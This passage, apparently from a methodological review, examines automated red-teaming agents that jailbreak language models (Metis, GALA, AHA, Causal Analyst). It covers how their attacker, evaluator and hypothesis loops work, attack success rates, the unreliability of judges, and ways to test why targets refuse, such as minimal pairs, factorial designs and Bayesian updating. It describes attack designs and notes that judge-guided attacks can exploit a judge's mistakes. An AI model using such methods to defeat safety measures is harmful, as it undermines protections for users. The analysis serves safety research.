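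| Version of Metis (ASR, %) | Llama-3-8B | Claude 3.7 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, one turn | 50.0 | 42.3 | 59.5 |
| Without the evaluator's suggestions, five turns | 86 | 46 | 72 |
| Without the attacker's reasoning, five turns | 82 | 66 | 74 |
| Without the list of known approaches, five turns | 78 | 60 | 76 |
| Complete, five turns | 88 | 86 | 93 |

According to the instructions in the paper's appendix, the attacker in the version without reasoning received only the previous score, not the written feedback. It had to pick an approach from the list and insert it into a fixed template. The 20-point drop on Claude 3.7 could therefore come from losing the diagnosis, the advice or the freedom to write its own prompts.

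A narrower change removed only the evaluator's suggestions. The evaluator still gave a score and a justification, and the attacker still diagnosed the target before each attempt. On Claude 3.7, this version reached only 46% in five turns, against 42.3% for the complete agent in one. It also did 20 points worse than the version that had neither diagnosis nor advice. If the diagnoses were reliably identifying Claude's defence, one would expect the opposite. The version with neither may have done better because it had to switch approach after every low score, whereas a diagnosing agent could persist with a mistaken explanation.

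This pattern does not appear on the other targets. On Llama-3-8B, the version without suggestions reached 86%, slightly above the version without reasoning, and on GPT-4o the two were 2 points apart. If each figure is based on about 100 requests, differences that small could easily be due to chance, while the 20-point difference on Claude 3.7 probably is not.

Removing the list of known approaches lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 26 points on Claude 3.7 and 10 on Llama-3-8B. Removing the reasoning lowered it less on both models, although Zhou and colleagues call the reasoning loop the primary driver of success. ASR also varied with the attacker model, from 92% with DeepSeek-R1 to 38% with a small Qwen model when GPT-4o was both evaluator and target. Better diagnosis may explain some of this gap, but more capable models also write better prompts.

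The ablations are good evidence that the reasoning and feedback together help the agent succeed. They do not show that the agent's stated beliefs are true, because every version changed how much text, advice or freedom the attacker had. None kept these constant while replacing the agent's diagnosis with a wrong one.

### Checking beliefs against known defences

In a summary for the ICML website, Zhou and colleagues write that the recorded reasoning lets researchers inspect why an attack succeeded or failed. This is true only if the agent recorded the actual reason. The four case studies in the appendix include the attacker's diagnoses and prompts, the target's replies and the evaluator's feedback, but none compares a diagnosis with independent information about the defence.

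In the case study on Llama-3-8B, the attacker attributes a refusal to keyword filtering. There may have been no filter, since the model is open and researchers can run it without one, and its headline attack success rate (ASR) matches the figure the paper gives elsewhere for the model with no added defence. If so, the attacker misidentified the kind of defence, although the model may still have reacted to particular words. Changing only those words would have tested whether it did, but the attacker rewrote the whole prompt between turns.

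In another case study, the attack succeeded on the first turn. The attacker wrote its diagnosis before the target had replied, so the diagnosis was a guess from general knowledge about language models. First-turn successes are common. Metis's average ASR was 50.0% with a budget of one turn, 79.2% with three and 89.2% with five. Metis therefore achieved more than half of its final success rate without any information from the target.

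The rise after the first turn might not come from diagnosis either. If every request had a 50% chance of success on each try, repetition alone would succeed on 87.5% of requests within three tries and 97% within five. Repetition would achieve less in practice because requests differ in difficulty, but the ablations do not include a version that simply tries again. The results for the three turn budgets also seem to come from separate runs. On o1, going from three turns to five raised ASR from 55.8% to 76.0%, while the average number of queries per success stayed at about 1.5. Extending the same runs would have raised that average to at least 2.2, because all the added successes would have come on the fourth or fifth turn.

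Zhou and colleagues did have targets whose defences they knew, because they added six defences to Llama-3-8B, one at a time. One randomly alters characters in the prompt, four use separate checks, and one is further safety training. ASR fell from 88% to between 40% and 80%. The paper reports only these success rates. The researchers could also have checked whether the attacker diagnosed a filter more often when one was present, for example by having people sort its diagnoses without knowing which defence was running.

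The paper's other evidence for target-specific diagnosis is that Metis used different strategies for the same request on different models. These strategies differed in meaning by an average of 0.427, on a scale where identical texts score 0. But the attacker ran at a setting that makes its output vary, so its strategies would also differ between two runs against the same model. Without a figure for that variation, the 0.427 is not enough to conclude that the agent adapted to anything. The agent also had no replies from the target to adapt to on the first turn.

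### The evaluator as adviser and judge

An evaluator's mistakes can affect a result like this by influencing what the attacker does during the conversation and by distorting the count of successes afterwards. *ATTCK-R* (2026), a paper on another multi-turn red-teaming agent, points out both effects. It estimates the distortion in the count from its judge's error rates, using the same relation between measured and true ASR as Chouldechova and colleagues, but that calculation leaves out the effect on the attacker.

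If the evaluator wrongly gives a score of 10, Metis ends the conversation and counts it as a success. A score that is too low can lead to a wrong diagnosis. For example, if the target answers the frozen-program question with a correct but very short instruction and the evaluator marks it as evasive, the attacker's next belief will describe a defence that was never triggered.

GPT-4o's 76.8% agreement with human experts is an average over the ten targets. Agreement was lowest, at 70%, on Claude 3.7, where the ablations also had their largest effects. The paper does not separate the disagreements into false successes and missed successes, and a raw agreement rate can be high by chance. If the evaluator passed 89% of a sample and the experts passed 85%, random labels in those proportions would agree 77% of the time. *ATTCK-R* gives a full table of its judge's errors and a kappa of 0.73, which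 corrects for chance agreement.

Zhou and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with automated judges, including HarmBench's own classifier (81.6% agreement) and Llama Guard 3 (69.3%). *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested both of these and two other judges against 6,642 human labels on attacked models' replies to HarmBench requests. On average, the four did only slightly better than chance. Human raters labelled only replies that another automated judge had already marked as harmful, so the sample contained many hard cases and accuracy in ordinary use would be higher. The researchers also warn that an attack guided by a judge may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is a risk for Metis too.

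The paper is also unclear about which model was the evaluator. The description of the experiments and an appendix both name GPT-4o. But in the table comparing evaluators, a DeepSeek-R1 attacker with a GPT-4o evaluator has ASRs of 86%, 84% and 92% on the three ablation targets, while the headline figures of 88%, 86% and 93% appear in the row where DeepSeek-R1 is the evaluator. The appendix adds that "a separate GPT-4o judge" determined success, which could mean separate from the attacker or from the evaluator that gave advice. If DeepSeek-R1 advised and GPT-4o judged, the two roles were not combined after all. If DeepSeek-R1 did both, the 76.8% agreement applies to a different judge from the one used for the headline results.

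These two evaluators produced nearly the same scores, but others did not. With GPT-5-chat as evaluator, ASR on Claude 3.7 was 36%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the evaluator's analytical ability limits the system, yet GPT-5-chat is newer than GPT-4o and did much worse in the role. It may have been a stricter judge, or less willing to give this kind of advice. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) reports that a judge's resistance to manipulation depends heavily on the model and the wording of its instructions. Rescoring the saved conversations with one fixed judge would show how much of the drop came from scoring and how much from advice.

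### GALA's structured record

GALA, an agent that Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Strategize Globally, Adapt Locally*, introduced in April 2025, keeps its belief as a form with fixed fields. After each reply, the attacker model updates the form, and a separate call to the same model uses it to plan the next prompt. After the refusal of the frozen-program question, the form might look like this:

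| Field | Possible entry | How a reader could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Type of response | Direct refusal | Read the reply |
| Refusals so far | 1 | Count them |
| Information still missing | How to close the program | Compare the reply with the goal |
| Approaches tried | Direct question | Read the prompts |
| Progress, from 0 to 1 | 0 | Have several people rate it |
| Policy apparently triggered | Violence | Only partly, if the reply mentions it |

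Most of these entries describe the conversation, so a reader can find mistakes in them. When Chen and colleagues replaced their usual attacker model, Qwen2.5-72B, with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, they found that the weaker model sometimes recorded partial answers as refusals and underestimated progress. Such errors are harder to count in a free-form paragraph like Metis's, because it mixes a description of the target's behaviour with the attacker's explanation of it.

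The form is flawed because its instructions allow the progress score to rise or stay the same but never fall. If the attacker overestimates its progress early on, it cannot lower the score when later replies reveal the mistake.

With up to five turns per conversation and one retry, GALA reached an ASR of 91% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 87% on Llama 3.1 8B and 92% on Llama 3.1 70B. GOAT, an earlier agent that works from the whole conversation instead of a form, reached 85%, 80% and 86%. GALA's lead seems to come from its ability to learn from one conversation to the next. When Chen and colleagues switched this learning off, GALA scored 80% on Llama 3.1 8B, the same as GOAT. They did not test GALA without the form, but this result does not suggest that the form alone raised the success rate.

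In GALA, the attacker decides when it has succeeded and can stop, and GPT-4 judges the results afterwards. With unlimited retries on Llama 3.1 8B, the attack success rate reached 91% rather than 100%, because GPT-4 rejected some of the successes the attacker had declared. In the setup described in the main text of the Metis paper, one evaluator both stops the attack and scores it, so the results cannot show such disagreements.

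The policy triggers field comes closest to a diagnosis. In one example from Chen and colleagues, the target gave a partial answer with a disclaimer, and the field's entry restates the disclaimer. That is a reasonable summary of the reply, but a target can cite a policy that had little to do with its refusal, or refuse without citing one. For the frozen-program question, "violence" would be a testable diagnosis only if the agent specified which feature of the question triggered it and how the target would respond if that feature changed.

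## Testing a hypothesis with controlled changes to the prompt

The earlier comparison of "kill" with "stop" in the frozen-program question works for any feature of a prompt. Let $F$ be a feature that a prompt either has or lacks, and let $c$ stand for everything else: the other words, the system instructions, the conversation so far and the target's settings. The effect of the feature in that context is

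$$\Delta_F(c) = P(\text{refusal} \mid do(F=1),\, c) - P(\text{refusal} \mid do(F=0),\, c).$$

The "do" means the tester sets the feature. The effect may differ between contexts, so a tester who wants a general answer has to average over many prompts.

### Why a log of replies is not enough

Observation alone can leave such an effect undetermined, as research on defending computer networks has proved. *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search* (Hammar, Dhir and Stadler, 2024) analyses CAGE-2, a benchmark in which a program protects a simulated network. The program sees network activity but not how far an intruder has got, and it can intervene, for instance by restoring a machine to a secure state. An intervention's effect is identifiable if the probabilities of the observed variables determine it uniquely in every model that fits a given causal diagram.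 The paper proves that the defender's problem is not identifiable.

To prove it, Hammar and colleagues use two models of a network with one machine. In both models the intruder always gains full control and the machine's service always stays up. In model A the reward is 1 if the intruder has full control and 0 otherwise, while in model B it is 1 if the service is up. These rewards would be odd in practice, but for the proof they only have to be possible. Without intervention, the defender observes the same things in both models, and the reward is 1 in both. If the defender forces the machine back to a state in which the intruder has scanned it but not broken in, the reward falls to 0 in model A and stays at 1 in model B. The defender could not have predicted which would happen by watching for longer. Hammar and colleagues conclude that the defender must either know the model or run controlled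 experiments.

The logged prompts from the earlier example can mislead a tester in the same way. Suppose every prompt containing the word "kill" was about violence and no other prompt was.

| Prompt | Target that reacts to the word | Target that reacts to violence |
|---|---|---|
| Logged, with "kill" | Refuses | Refuses |
| Logged, without "kill" | Answers | Answers |
| New: "How do I kill a Python process?" | Refuses | Answers |

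A million more entries of the same kind would fit both targets equally well, but the two targets answer the new question differently. Experiments like this are easy to run on a chatbot because the tester can send almost any prompt. They show how the prompt affects the reply, though different internal mechanisms could still produce identical replies.

### Changing one feature at a time

The simplest experiment is a minimal pair, two prompts that differ in a single respect. "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I stop a Python process?" come close, but their meanings differ slightly. On Linux and macOS, `kill` is the usual command for ending a process, and stopping a process can mean pausing it. If the target answers only the version with "stop", it may be reacting to the milder word or to the slightly different question. Trying "end" and "terminate" as well would make the result less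 likely to depend on one replacement. The tester also needs a control for the effect of editing itself, such as replacing inert words, as Zhang and colleagues did.

Longer prompts are harder to match. For *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 47 sets of three scientific research prompts, meant to vary the level of risk while keeping the task constant. They checked that prompts at the three levels had similar lengths and that no technical term appeared at only one level. But these checks compared whole groups of prompts, so they did not find differences within a set. In the set printed as an example, one version asks for a protocol and another for a methodology, and the two name different software. If a target refused only the riskier version, risk would be the most likely reason, but the wording could have contributed.

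Rewriting a prompt completely makes the result even harder to interpret. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) tested commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. One experiment used 265 requests that a model had refused, each rewritten to ask for a different kind of output on the same topic. The models answered 263 of the rewritten requests on all four tries. Jordan calculated from the original refusal rates that about 29 would have passed this test if rewriting made no difference. Rewriting clearly mattered, but it changed both the wording and the kind of output, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. Jordan acknowledges that it lacks a control that rewords the request but asks for the same kind of output.

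The context $c$ includes earlier messages, which is a problem for agents that test hypotheses in the middle of a conversation. Jordan began a fresh conversation for every trial and compared asking a question directly with asking it after a harmless factual question on the same topic. Asking the harmless question first lowered the share of answers on all nine models, by 3.7 to 34.5 percentage points. Metis changes its prompt on every turn, but the conversation also gets longer, and either could change the reply. Its conversations therefore do not provide minimal pairs.

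System instructions can matter even more. Weidener and colleagues tried four alternative sets of system instructions on five models, using 36 of their prompts. Refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points on the two Anthropic models, but by 26.7 to 86.7 on the other three. An effect that a tester measures in one product may therefore be absent from another built on the same model.

### Testing several features together

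Changing one feature at a time can miss effects that depend on a combination. A factorial design tests every combination instead. Here are hypothetical refusal rates for four versions of the question, with two verbs and two programming languages:

| | "a Python process" | "a Java process" |
|---|---|---|
| "kill" | 60% | 10% |
| "stop" | 10% | 5% |

The effect of "kill" is 50 points with Python and 5 points with Java. The difference between these effects, 45 points, is the interaction. With $r$ for the refusal rate, and 1 or 0 for whether each feature is present, it is

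$$I = [r(1,1) - r(0,1)] - [r(1,0) - r(0,0)].$$

One possible explanation is that the target interprets "python" as a snake when "kill" comes before it. A tester would have blamed the verb after comparing only the two Python questions, or the name of the language after comparing only the two "kill" questions.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), a study of psychological effects in language models, tests every combination of two ways of labelling a task, two kinds of content and three personas (descriptions of a character for the model to adopt), which makes 12 conditions. Each condition runs with 20 random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices) and 8 to 12 items. Testing every combination helps separate the effects of the factors, but a factor can still change something other than what it is named for. The researchers point out that their persona descriptions share words with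 several of the behaviours they measure, so a persona might change the results through its vocabulary rather than the character it describes.

Full factorial designs soon become too large, since ten on/off features already give 1,024 combinations. A tester can draw combinations at random instead. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) did this in *No for Some, Yes for Others* to study harmless tasks that models wrongly refuse. They asked 16 small and medium-sized open models to label texts while adopting one of 15 personas, defined by gender, race, religion or disability. The three tasks were to judge whether one sentence follows from another, how polite a text is and how offensive it is. The instructions came in nine versions, which combined three wordings with three degrees of strictness about the form of the answer. Each text received ten of the 135 possible combinations of persona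 and instructions. Because these were drawn at random, any link between persona and refusal is unlikely to come from the texts or the instructions.

Average refusal rates were 14.7% for offensiveness, 5.6% for politeness and 1.4% for the sentence task. On offensiveness, Llama2-13B refused 87% of the time and Qwen2.5-32B never did. To rank the factors, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues used a sensitivity measure based on how far the refusal rate moves, on average, once one knows the value of a factor. If $r$ is the overall rate and $r_x$ the rate when factor $X$ has value $x$, the measure is proportional to

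$$\sum_x P(X=x)\,|r_x - r|.$$

The choice of model had the largest effect, followed by the task, the persona and the version of the instructions. The researchers conclude that earlier work may have overestimated the effect of personas.

The ranking is an average over one particular selection of models, some of which almost never refuse, so it can hide large effects in the others. On the offensiveness task, Gemma2-9B refused 39.7% of the time when the instructions left the form of the answer open, and 13.2% of the time across all three degrees of strictness. Since the three were about equally common, nearly all of this model's refusals came from the open form. The same is true of Qwen1.5-32B. Someone diagnosing either model should look at the instructions first, although they ranked last.

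Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor multiplies the odds of refusal (the chance of refusing divided by the chance of answering). The coefficient for the Black persona was 2.62, which multiplies the odds by about 14 relative to the study's reference persona. This raises a refusal rate of 1% to 12%, and one of 50% to 93%. The regression lists no interactions, so each persona has the same multiplier for every model and task. The study's other results suggest this is too simple, because several Llama models refused most often with the Black and white personas, while Qwen1.5-32B refused most often with the non-binary and transgender personas.

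The measurements also have limits. The researchers set the models to choose the most likely word at each step and collected one reply per prompt. They counted a reply as a refusal if it opened with a phrase from a list that includes "no," and "I cannot". Some prompts are yes-or-no questions about how a person would label a text, so a few ordinary answers may have counted as refusals.

### How much refusals vary by chance

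Replies to an unchanged prompt vary because language models usually choose each word at random from a set of likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how often they pick less likely words, and at temperature 0 they should always pick the most likely. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how refusals vary by sending 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, at four temperatures and with five random seeds at each. A judge model labelled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer.

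The label changed at least once over the 20 runs for 18 to 28% of the requests, depending on the model. When only the seed differed, it changed for 4.9 to 12.0% of requests at temperature 0 and for 12.6 to 23.6% at temperature 1. Part of this variation comes from uncertainty about what counts as a refusal. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average over the four models fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. The variation also differed by subject. About nine in ten copyright requests gave clearly unstable results, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm did.

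Setting the temperature to 0, which stops the model choosing words at random, does not remove the variation. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that 12 to 58% of replies were identical when the researchers repeated their runs with the same prompts at this setting. Replies differ because computers process prompts in batches, and the make-up of a batch changes the order in which the machine adds numbers and therefore how it rounds them. When two words are almost equally likely, the rounding can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply then diverges. The verdict on whether the target refused changed in only 1.0 to 4.3% of cases.

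The judge's labels can vary too. Larsen found 154 requests to which Qwen 2.5 had given five identical replies at temperature 0. For nine of them, the judge model did not give all five replies the same label. A tester who runs every prompt several times but judges each reply once will count such errors as changes in the target's behaviour.

These variations determine how many runs a comparison needs. With $n$ runs of each version, the standard error of the estimated effect is

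$$\sqrt{\frac{r_1(1-r_1)}{n} + \frac{r_0(1-r_0)}{n}},$$

where $r_1$ and $r_0$ are the refusal rates with and without the feature. In the earlier example, with ten runs of each version, the 50-point difference between "kill" and "stop" has a standard error of about 18. The word very probably matters, but the effect could be 20 points or 80. For a difference of 10 points between rates near 50%, even a standard error of 5 points takes about 200 runs of each version. Larsen's recommendations are much lower, from one to ten samples per prompt, because they are for finding the label a target gives most often. That is an easier task than measuring how far a change shifts the probability.

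Repeating one pair improves the estimate for that pair only. Jordan used 60 questions with ten runs each and averaged the differences across questions. Most of the spread came from real differences between questions, so new questions would have made the average more precise than further repeats would. An agent needs repeats to find out why the target refused one question, and it also needs many questions to find a rule about the target.

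Another difficulty is that, after many rewrites, an agent may get an answer that the original prompt would also have produced if repeated. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to 1.6% of a set of harmful requests when the researchers took its single most likely reply to each. When they drew 10,000 replies to each unchanged request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. In a test described in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, a model answered 50 unchanged requests 100 times each, and the share with at least one success was 100%, 80% or 50%, depending on the judge.

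### One question and three explanations

How much should a single changed reply count? Take a target that has refused "How do I kill a Python process?" A tester considers three explanations and, after the refusal, finds them equally likely:

- the word "kill" triggers refusals;
- the topic, controlling a computer's processes, triggers them;
- the target refuses questions like this by chance, about half the time.

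Before sending the question with "kill" replaced by "stop", the tester writes down how likely the target is to answer under each explanation. If the word triggers the refusal, the target should answer with probability 0.9. If the topic triggers it, the probability is 0.1, because the new question has the same topic. If refusals happen by chance, it is 0.5.

The target answers. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the probability of what happened, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For the word trigger,

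$$P(\text{word} \mid \text{answer}) = \frac{\tfrac13 \times 0.9}{\tfrac13 \times 0.9 + \tfrac13 \times 0.1 + \tfrac13 \times 0.5} = 0.60.$$

| Explanation | Before the test | After one answer | After three independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word trigger | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Topic trigger | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance refusal | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.15 |

One answer is good evidence against the topic trigger but leaves the probability of chance refusal at 0.33. An answer is only 1.8 times as likely under the word trigger as under chance, so a tester who concludes at this point that the word caused the refusal will be wrong 40% of the time, even if all the assumptions are correct. Three answers raise the ratio to 1.8³, or about 5.8.

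The answers have to be independent, so each needs a fresh conversation. Even then, at temperature 0 the target may repeat the same reply, in which case three answers count as only one observation. The calculation also assumes that the probability of an answer under chance refusal is exactly 0.5. If the tester does not know this rate and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, the probability of three answers in a row under chance refusal is 1/4 instead of 1/8. The probability of the word-trigger hypothesis then ends at 0.74 instead of 0.85.

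Asking more "stop" questions cannot show whether a word in the original question triggered the refusal or the target refused by chance. A target that refuses only 10% of such questions by chance would answer the "stop" version with probability 0.9, and a target that refuses because of the trigger word would answer it too. Sending the original question again as a control can separate the two explanations, because the target would refuse again if the word triggered the refusal but would probably answer if the refusal was chance. A controlled test therefore runs both versions, although an agent whose aim is to get an answer has little reason to return to a prompt that failed.

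The starting probabilities also matter, and data can improve them. Jordan collected prompts that a model had refused, leaving out the clearly harmful ones, and sent each four more times. Depending on the model, only 1.9 to 15.0% of them produced a mixture of refusals and answers, whereas a target that refused with probability 0.5 each time would produce a mixture for 87.5% of them. So for these models, a 50% chance of refusal is seldom the explanation. A tester who started with 0.10 for chance and 0.45 for each of the other two explanations would reach 0.81 for the word trigger after a single answer.

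All these figures depend on the right explanation being on the list. If the target refuses because "kill" and "Python" occur together, it will answer when "stop" replaces "kill", just as it would if "kill" alone caused the refusal. Applying Bayes' rule will then wrongly increase the probability that the word alone is the cause. Changing the programming language as well as the verb, as in the factorial table, would reveal the mistake.

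### Looking for causes in 35,000 attempts

Testing features one by one is slow, and some researchers try to learn many effects at once from a large collection of attempts. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this with a system called Causal Analyst, described in *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense*. They combined 100 attack templates with 50 harmful queries and sent each of the 5,000 prompts to seven models released between August 2023 and October 2024, a total of 35,000 attempts. Simple programs or GPT-4o then labelled each prompt for 37 features, such as its length, its tone and the number of steps in the task. The replies fell into five categories, including refusals, warnings and harmful answers.

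The system learned a causal graph from these labels, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first influences the second. The 37 features and five reply categories allow 1,764 possible arrows, and the researchers ruled out all but 628 in advance. Causal Analyst drew 213 arrows, while two standard methods drew 174 and 381 from the same data. An intermediate count is not evidence that the arrows are right, though Pan and colleagues consider 213 a good balance between too few and too many.

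The collection is partly a controlled experiment. Every template occurs with every query, so differences between queries cannot explain differences between templates. But most features belong to the template, so switching templates can change several features at once. If long templates also tend to contain many steps, the data can show that such templates succeed more often, but not whether the length or the number of steps is responsible.

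For questions about template features, then, the effective size of the collection is closer to 100 than to 35,000. More queries and models make the success rate of each template more precise but add no new combinations of features. One hundred templates can be enough to estimate 37 separate effects, provided that the effects simply add up and no feature is an exact combination of others. Correlation makes the estimates less precise. If the other features predict a given feature with a squared correlation of $R^2$, the variance of its estimated effect grows by a factor of

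$$\frac{1}{1-R^2}.$$

At $R^2 = 0.9$, the standard error is about 3.2 times what it would be without correlation. Some correlation is unavoidable because the list includes both broad types of attack and their subtypes. Interactions between features cannot be estimated without further assumptions, since 37 features form 666 pairs.

An unrecorded influence could also distort the method's results. Pan and colleagues took some templates from public sources and wrote others. Developers may have trained their models to resist well-known templates, in which case any feature common among those would appear to prevent success. Pan and colleagues also sent each prompt to each model only once, so the data include the chance variation that Larsen measured. That variation probably matters less than the correlations, because it tends to average out over 350 attempts per template.

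Pan and colleagues checked their graph by shuffling the data so that the outcomes no longer matched the features, then retraining the system. The number of arrows fell from 213 to 78, and the F1 score, which measures how well the system predicts the type of reply, fell from 0.81 to 0.66. The two graphs differed by 135 arrows, exactly 213 minus 78, so all 78 arrows from the shuffled data must also be in the original graph. These may be real links between features, which shuffling the outcomes would leave intact, or products of the method. It would help to know how many of them point to a type of reply, because none of those could be real.

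The check is good evidence that the features and the replies are related, but it does not show that the relation is causal, because shuffling removes both causal and non-causal associations between features and outcomes. For example, if the number of steps caused success and length was only correlated with the number of steps, shuffling would remove the association of each with success, so a graph that wrongly identified length as the cause would pass as easily as a correct one.

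The follow-up tests are more informative because they change prompts. Pan and colleagues trained a model to strengthen the features marked as direct causes in the graph, then used it to rewrite prompts for four of the targets. The attack success rate (ASR) rose by 0.7 to 4.4 points on their own prompts and by 0.2 to 15.8 points on two public benchmarks. To test whether the added length explained the gains, they padded the original prompts for two targets with meaningless tokens to almost the same length as the rewritten ones. Padding raised ASR by at most 1 point on one target and lowered it slightly on the other, while rewriting raised it by 4.4 and 0.7 points. Length alone therefore does not explain the larger gain. The 0.7-point gain could easily be due to chance if the test used only a few hundred prompts per target.

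Padding is a weak control because it adds no meaning. The rewriting model had learned from pairs of weakened and original attack prompts, so it may have made prompts more like successful attacks in many ways. A fairer comparison would use the same kind of model to strengthen features that the graph does not mark as causes, adding about as much meaningful text. If those rewrites worked equally well, the graph would have contributed nothing. Pan and colleagues did not include this comparison, so their results show that the rewriting can help but not that the graph picked the right features.

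## Stating the hypothesis before the attack

A controlled comparison is much less useful if the tester decides only afterwards what the result should have been. Suppose an agent rewrites the frozen-program question five times and the target answers the fifth version, which leaves out the word "kill". The agent then writes that this word caused the earlier refusals. If the successful version had kept the word and mentioned a spreadsheet, the agent could have written that the target needed more context. Since the agent could have fitted an explanation to either result, the fit is no evidence that the explanation is true.

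Psychologists use the term HARKing for hypothesising after the results are known. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) describes a form of it in machine learning, where researchers try many ideas on a benchmark and publish only the most promising. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) points out that people can also do it unintentionally, through hindsight or confirmation bias. AI systems have a related problem. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) cite findings that systems built to carry out whole research projects often adjust their analyses until one gives a positive result, without being told to.

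The usual remedy is preregistration, in which researchers record their hypotheses and methods before they collect data. Thomas and colleagues stress that this protects a study only if the data do not exist yet. Anyone can query a released language model at any time, so a researcher could try a prompt first and later present the result as a prediction. Thomas and colleagues propose committing to an analysis and running it on the next suitable model released. In their tests on tasks with no real effect, about 73% of the set-ups that produced a false effect on one model did not produce one on the next. An agent that makes predictions about a target needs a similar safeguard, such as a complete log of its queries.

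*Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020) argues that readers can recognise poor theorising even when the hypothesis was not stated in advance. An explanation written after a success can be true, and a tester can check it on new questions, but the success that suggested the explanation should not also count as a test of it.

A falsifier is an observation, named in advance, that would count against a hypothesis. If an agent thinks the word "kill" triggers refusals, it expects the target to refuse the question about killing weeds in a patio, so an answer would be a falsifier. The Metis agent doesn't have to name one.

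### One round of Agent Hacks Agents

*Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) presents AHA, a red-teaming agent that has to commit to a hypothesis, and to a result that would disprove it, before each attempt. Its targets are also agents, which can edit files and run commands. Each combines a language model with a harness, the program that gives the model its tools. The harnesses were Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and the models were MiniMax-M2.7, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, all from other companies. AHA mostly tries to explain why a defence failed, whereas Metis tries to explain why the target refused.

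A coordinating model picks a test case and assigns each job to a separate sub-agent. One sub-agent writes the hypothesis, which must state the supposed weakness in the target's reasoning, the failure that weakness should produce, and the result that would disprove the hypothesis. Another designs an attempt to test the hypothesis. Its instructions forbid switching to a different explanation, even if it thinks the hypothesis is weak.

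The target then receives the attempt in a fresh sandbox, an isolated environment where its actions can do no real damage. The benchmark's own judge decides whether the attack succeeded. A third sub-agent compares the record of the run with the hypothesis and gives it one of three labels:

- confirmed, if the predicted failure happened in the way the hypothesis described;
- falsified, if the falsifier occurred;
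- inconclusive, if neither happened, for instance because the run crashed.

An attack that succeeds for a different reason does not count as a confirmation.

Every ten rounds, a critic that has not taken part in the work audits the record. It checks whether the agent is exploiting the judge's mistakes, neglecting some kinds of harm or writing hypotheses too vague to test. It also checks whether the agent has tried combining its findings. The sub-agent that writes hypotheses reads the critic's comments during the next ten rounds.

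AHA stores what it learns as "vulnerability concepts". Each contains an explanation, the condition that makes the failure possible, an example attack, the harmful outcome and a falsifier. One concept is that the target takes privileged actions without independently checking who authorised them. It would be falsified if the target made this check. AHA recorded eight confirmations of this concept and no falsifications.

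That falsifier is informative because it refers to a particular step in the target's behaviour. Others come closer to describing a failed attack. In two of the three detailed case studies that Mao and colleagues present, a plain refusal is among the falsifiers, and in the third the falsifier is that the target doesn't take the harmful action. If such an attack succeeds, that falsifier has not occurred, whatever the reason for the success. Testing the explanation then depends almost entirely on the sub-agent that decides whether the attack worked as predicted.

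### When a hypothesis counts as established

AHA promotes a concept to the set it will use on new cases when the concept has at least three confirmations, at least one of them a successful attack. It also needs a high enough confidence score. If $C$ is the number of confirmations and $F$ the number of falsifications, the requirement is

$$\frac{C+1}{C+F+2} \ge 0.6.$$

Inconclusive runs do not count. The added 1 and 2 pull the score towards one half, which keeps it from reaching 100% after a few lucky results. If every confirmation rate from 0 to 1 is considered equally likely before the runs, the score equals the expected rate after them.

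| Confirmations | Falsifications | Score | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.80 | Yes |
| 3 | 1 | 0.67 | Yes |
| 3 | 2 | 0.57 | No |
| 4 | 2 | 0.63 | Yes |
| 5 | 3 | 0.60 | Yes |

How often this rule would let a false explanation through depends on how often the labelling sub-agent would confirm one by mistake. A false explanation also gets several chances to pass, because AHA can check the rule after every run. The next table assumes that the runs are independent and that at least one of the confirmations is a successful attack.

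| Chance that a run wrongly confirms the explanation | Promoted within 4 conclusive runs | Promoted within 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8% | 12% |
| 50% | 31% | 47% |
| 80% | 82% | 96% |

The rule therefore protects well against a single lucky success but poorly against a labeller that is too lenient. AHA's promoted concepts averaged between five and six conclusive observations each.

A stricter method is to set the acceptable rate of false positives, $\alpha$, in advance. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) does this with POPPER, a system of language-model agents that tests scientific hypotheses on existing data. Given a claim that a gene regulates some substance, for example, POPPER identifies a measurable difference that should exist if the claim is true, then tests for it. It designs each test before seeing the data and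 converts the result into an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when there is no real effect. It multiplies the e-values from successive tests and accepts the claim once the product reaches $1/\alpha$. If the tests are valid and relevant, the chance of ever accepting a false claim is at most $\alpha$, even though POPPER can stop testing as soon as it reaches that threshold.

Huang and colleagues then tested this in practice. They shuffled the data so that the hypotheses were false, set $\alpha$ to 10% and found that POPPER accepted between 8% and 10% of them. Without a separate check that each test was relevant to the hypothesis, it accepted 13% to 34%. With a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, it accepted 23% on one set of problems and 78% on another. The formal rule did not keep false acceptances within 10% when the model designed or interpreted the tests badly.

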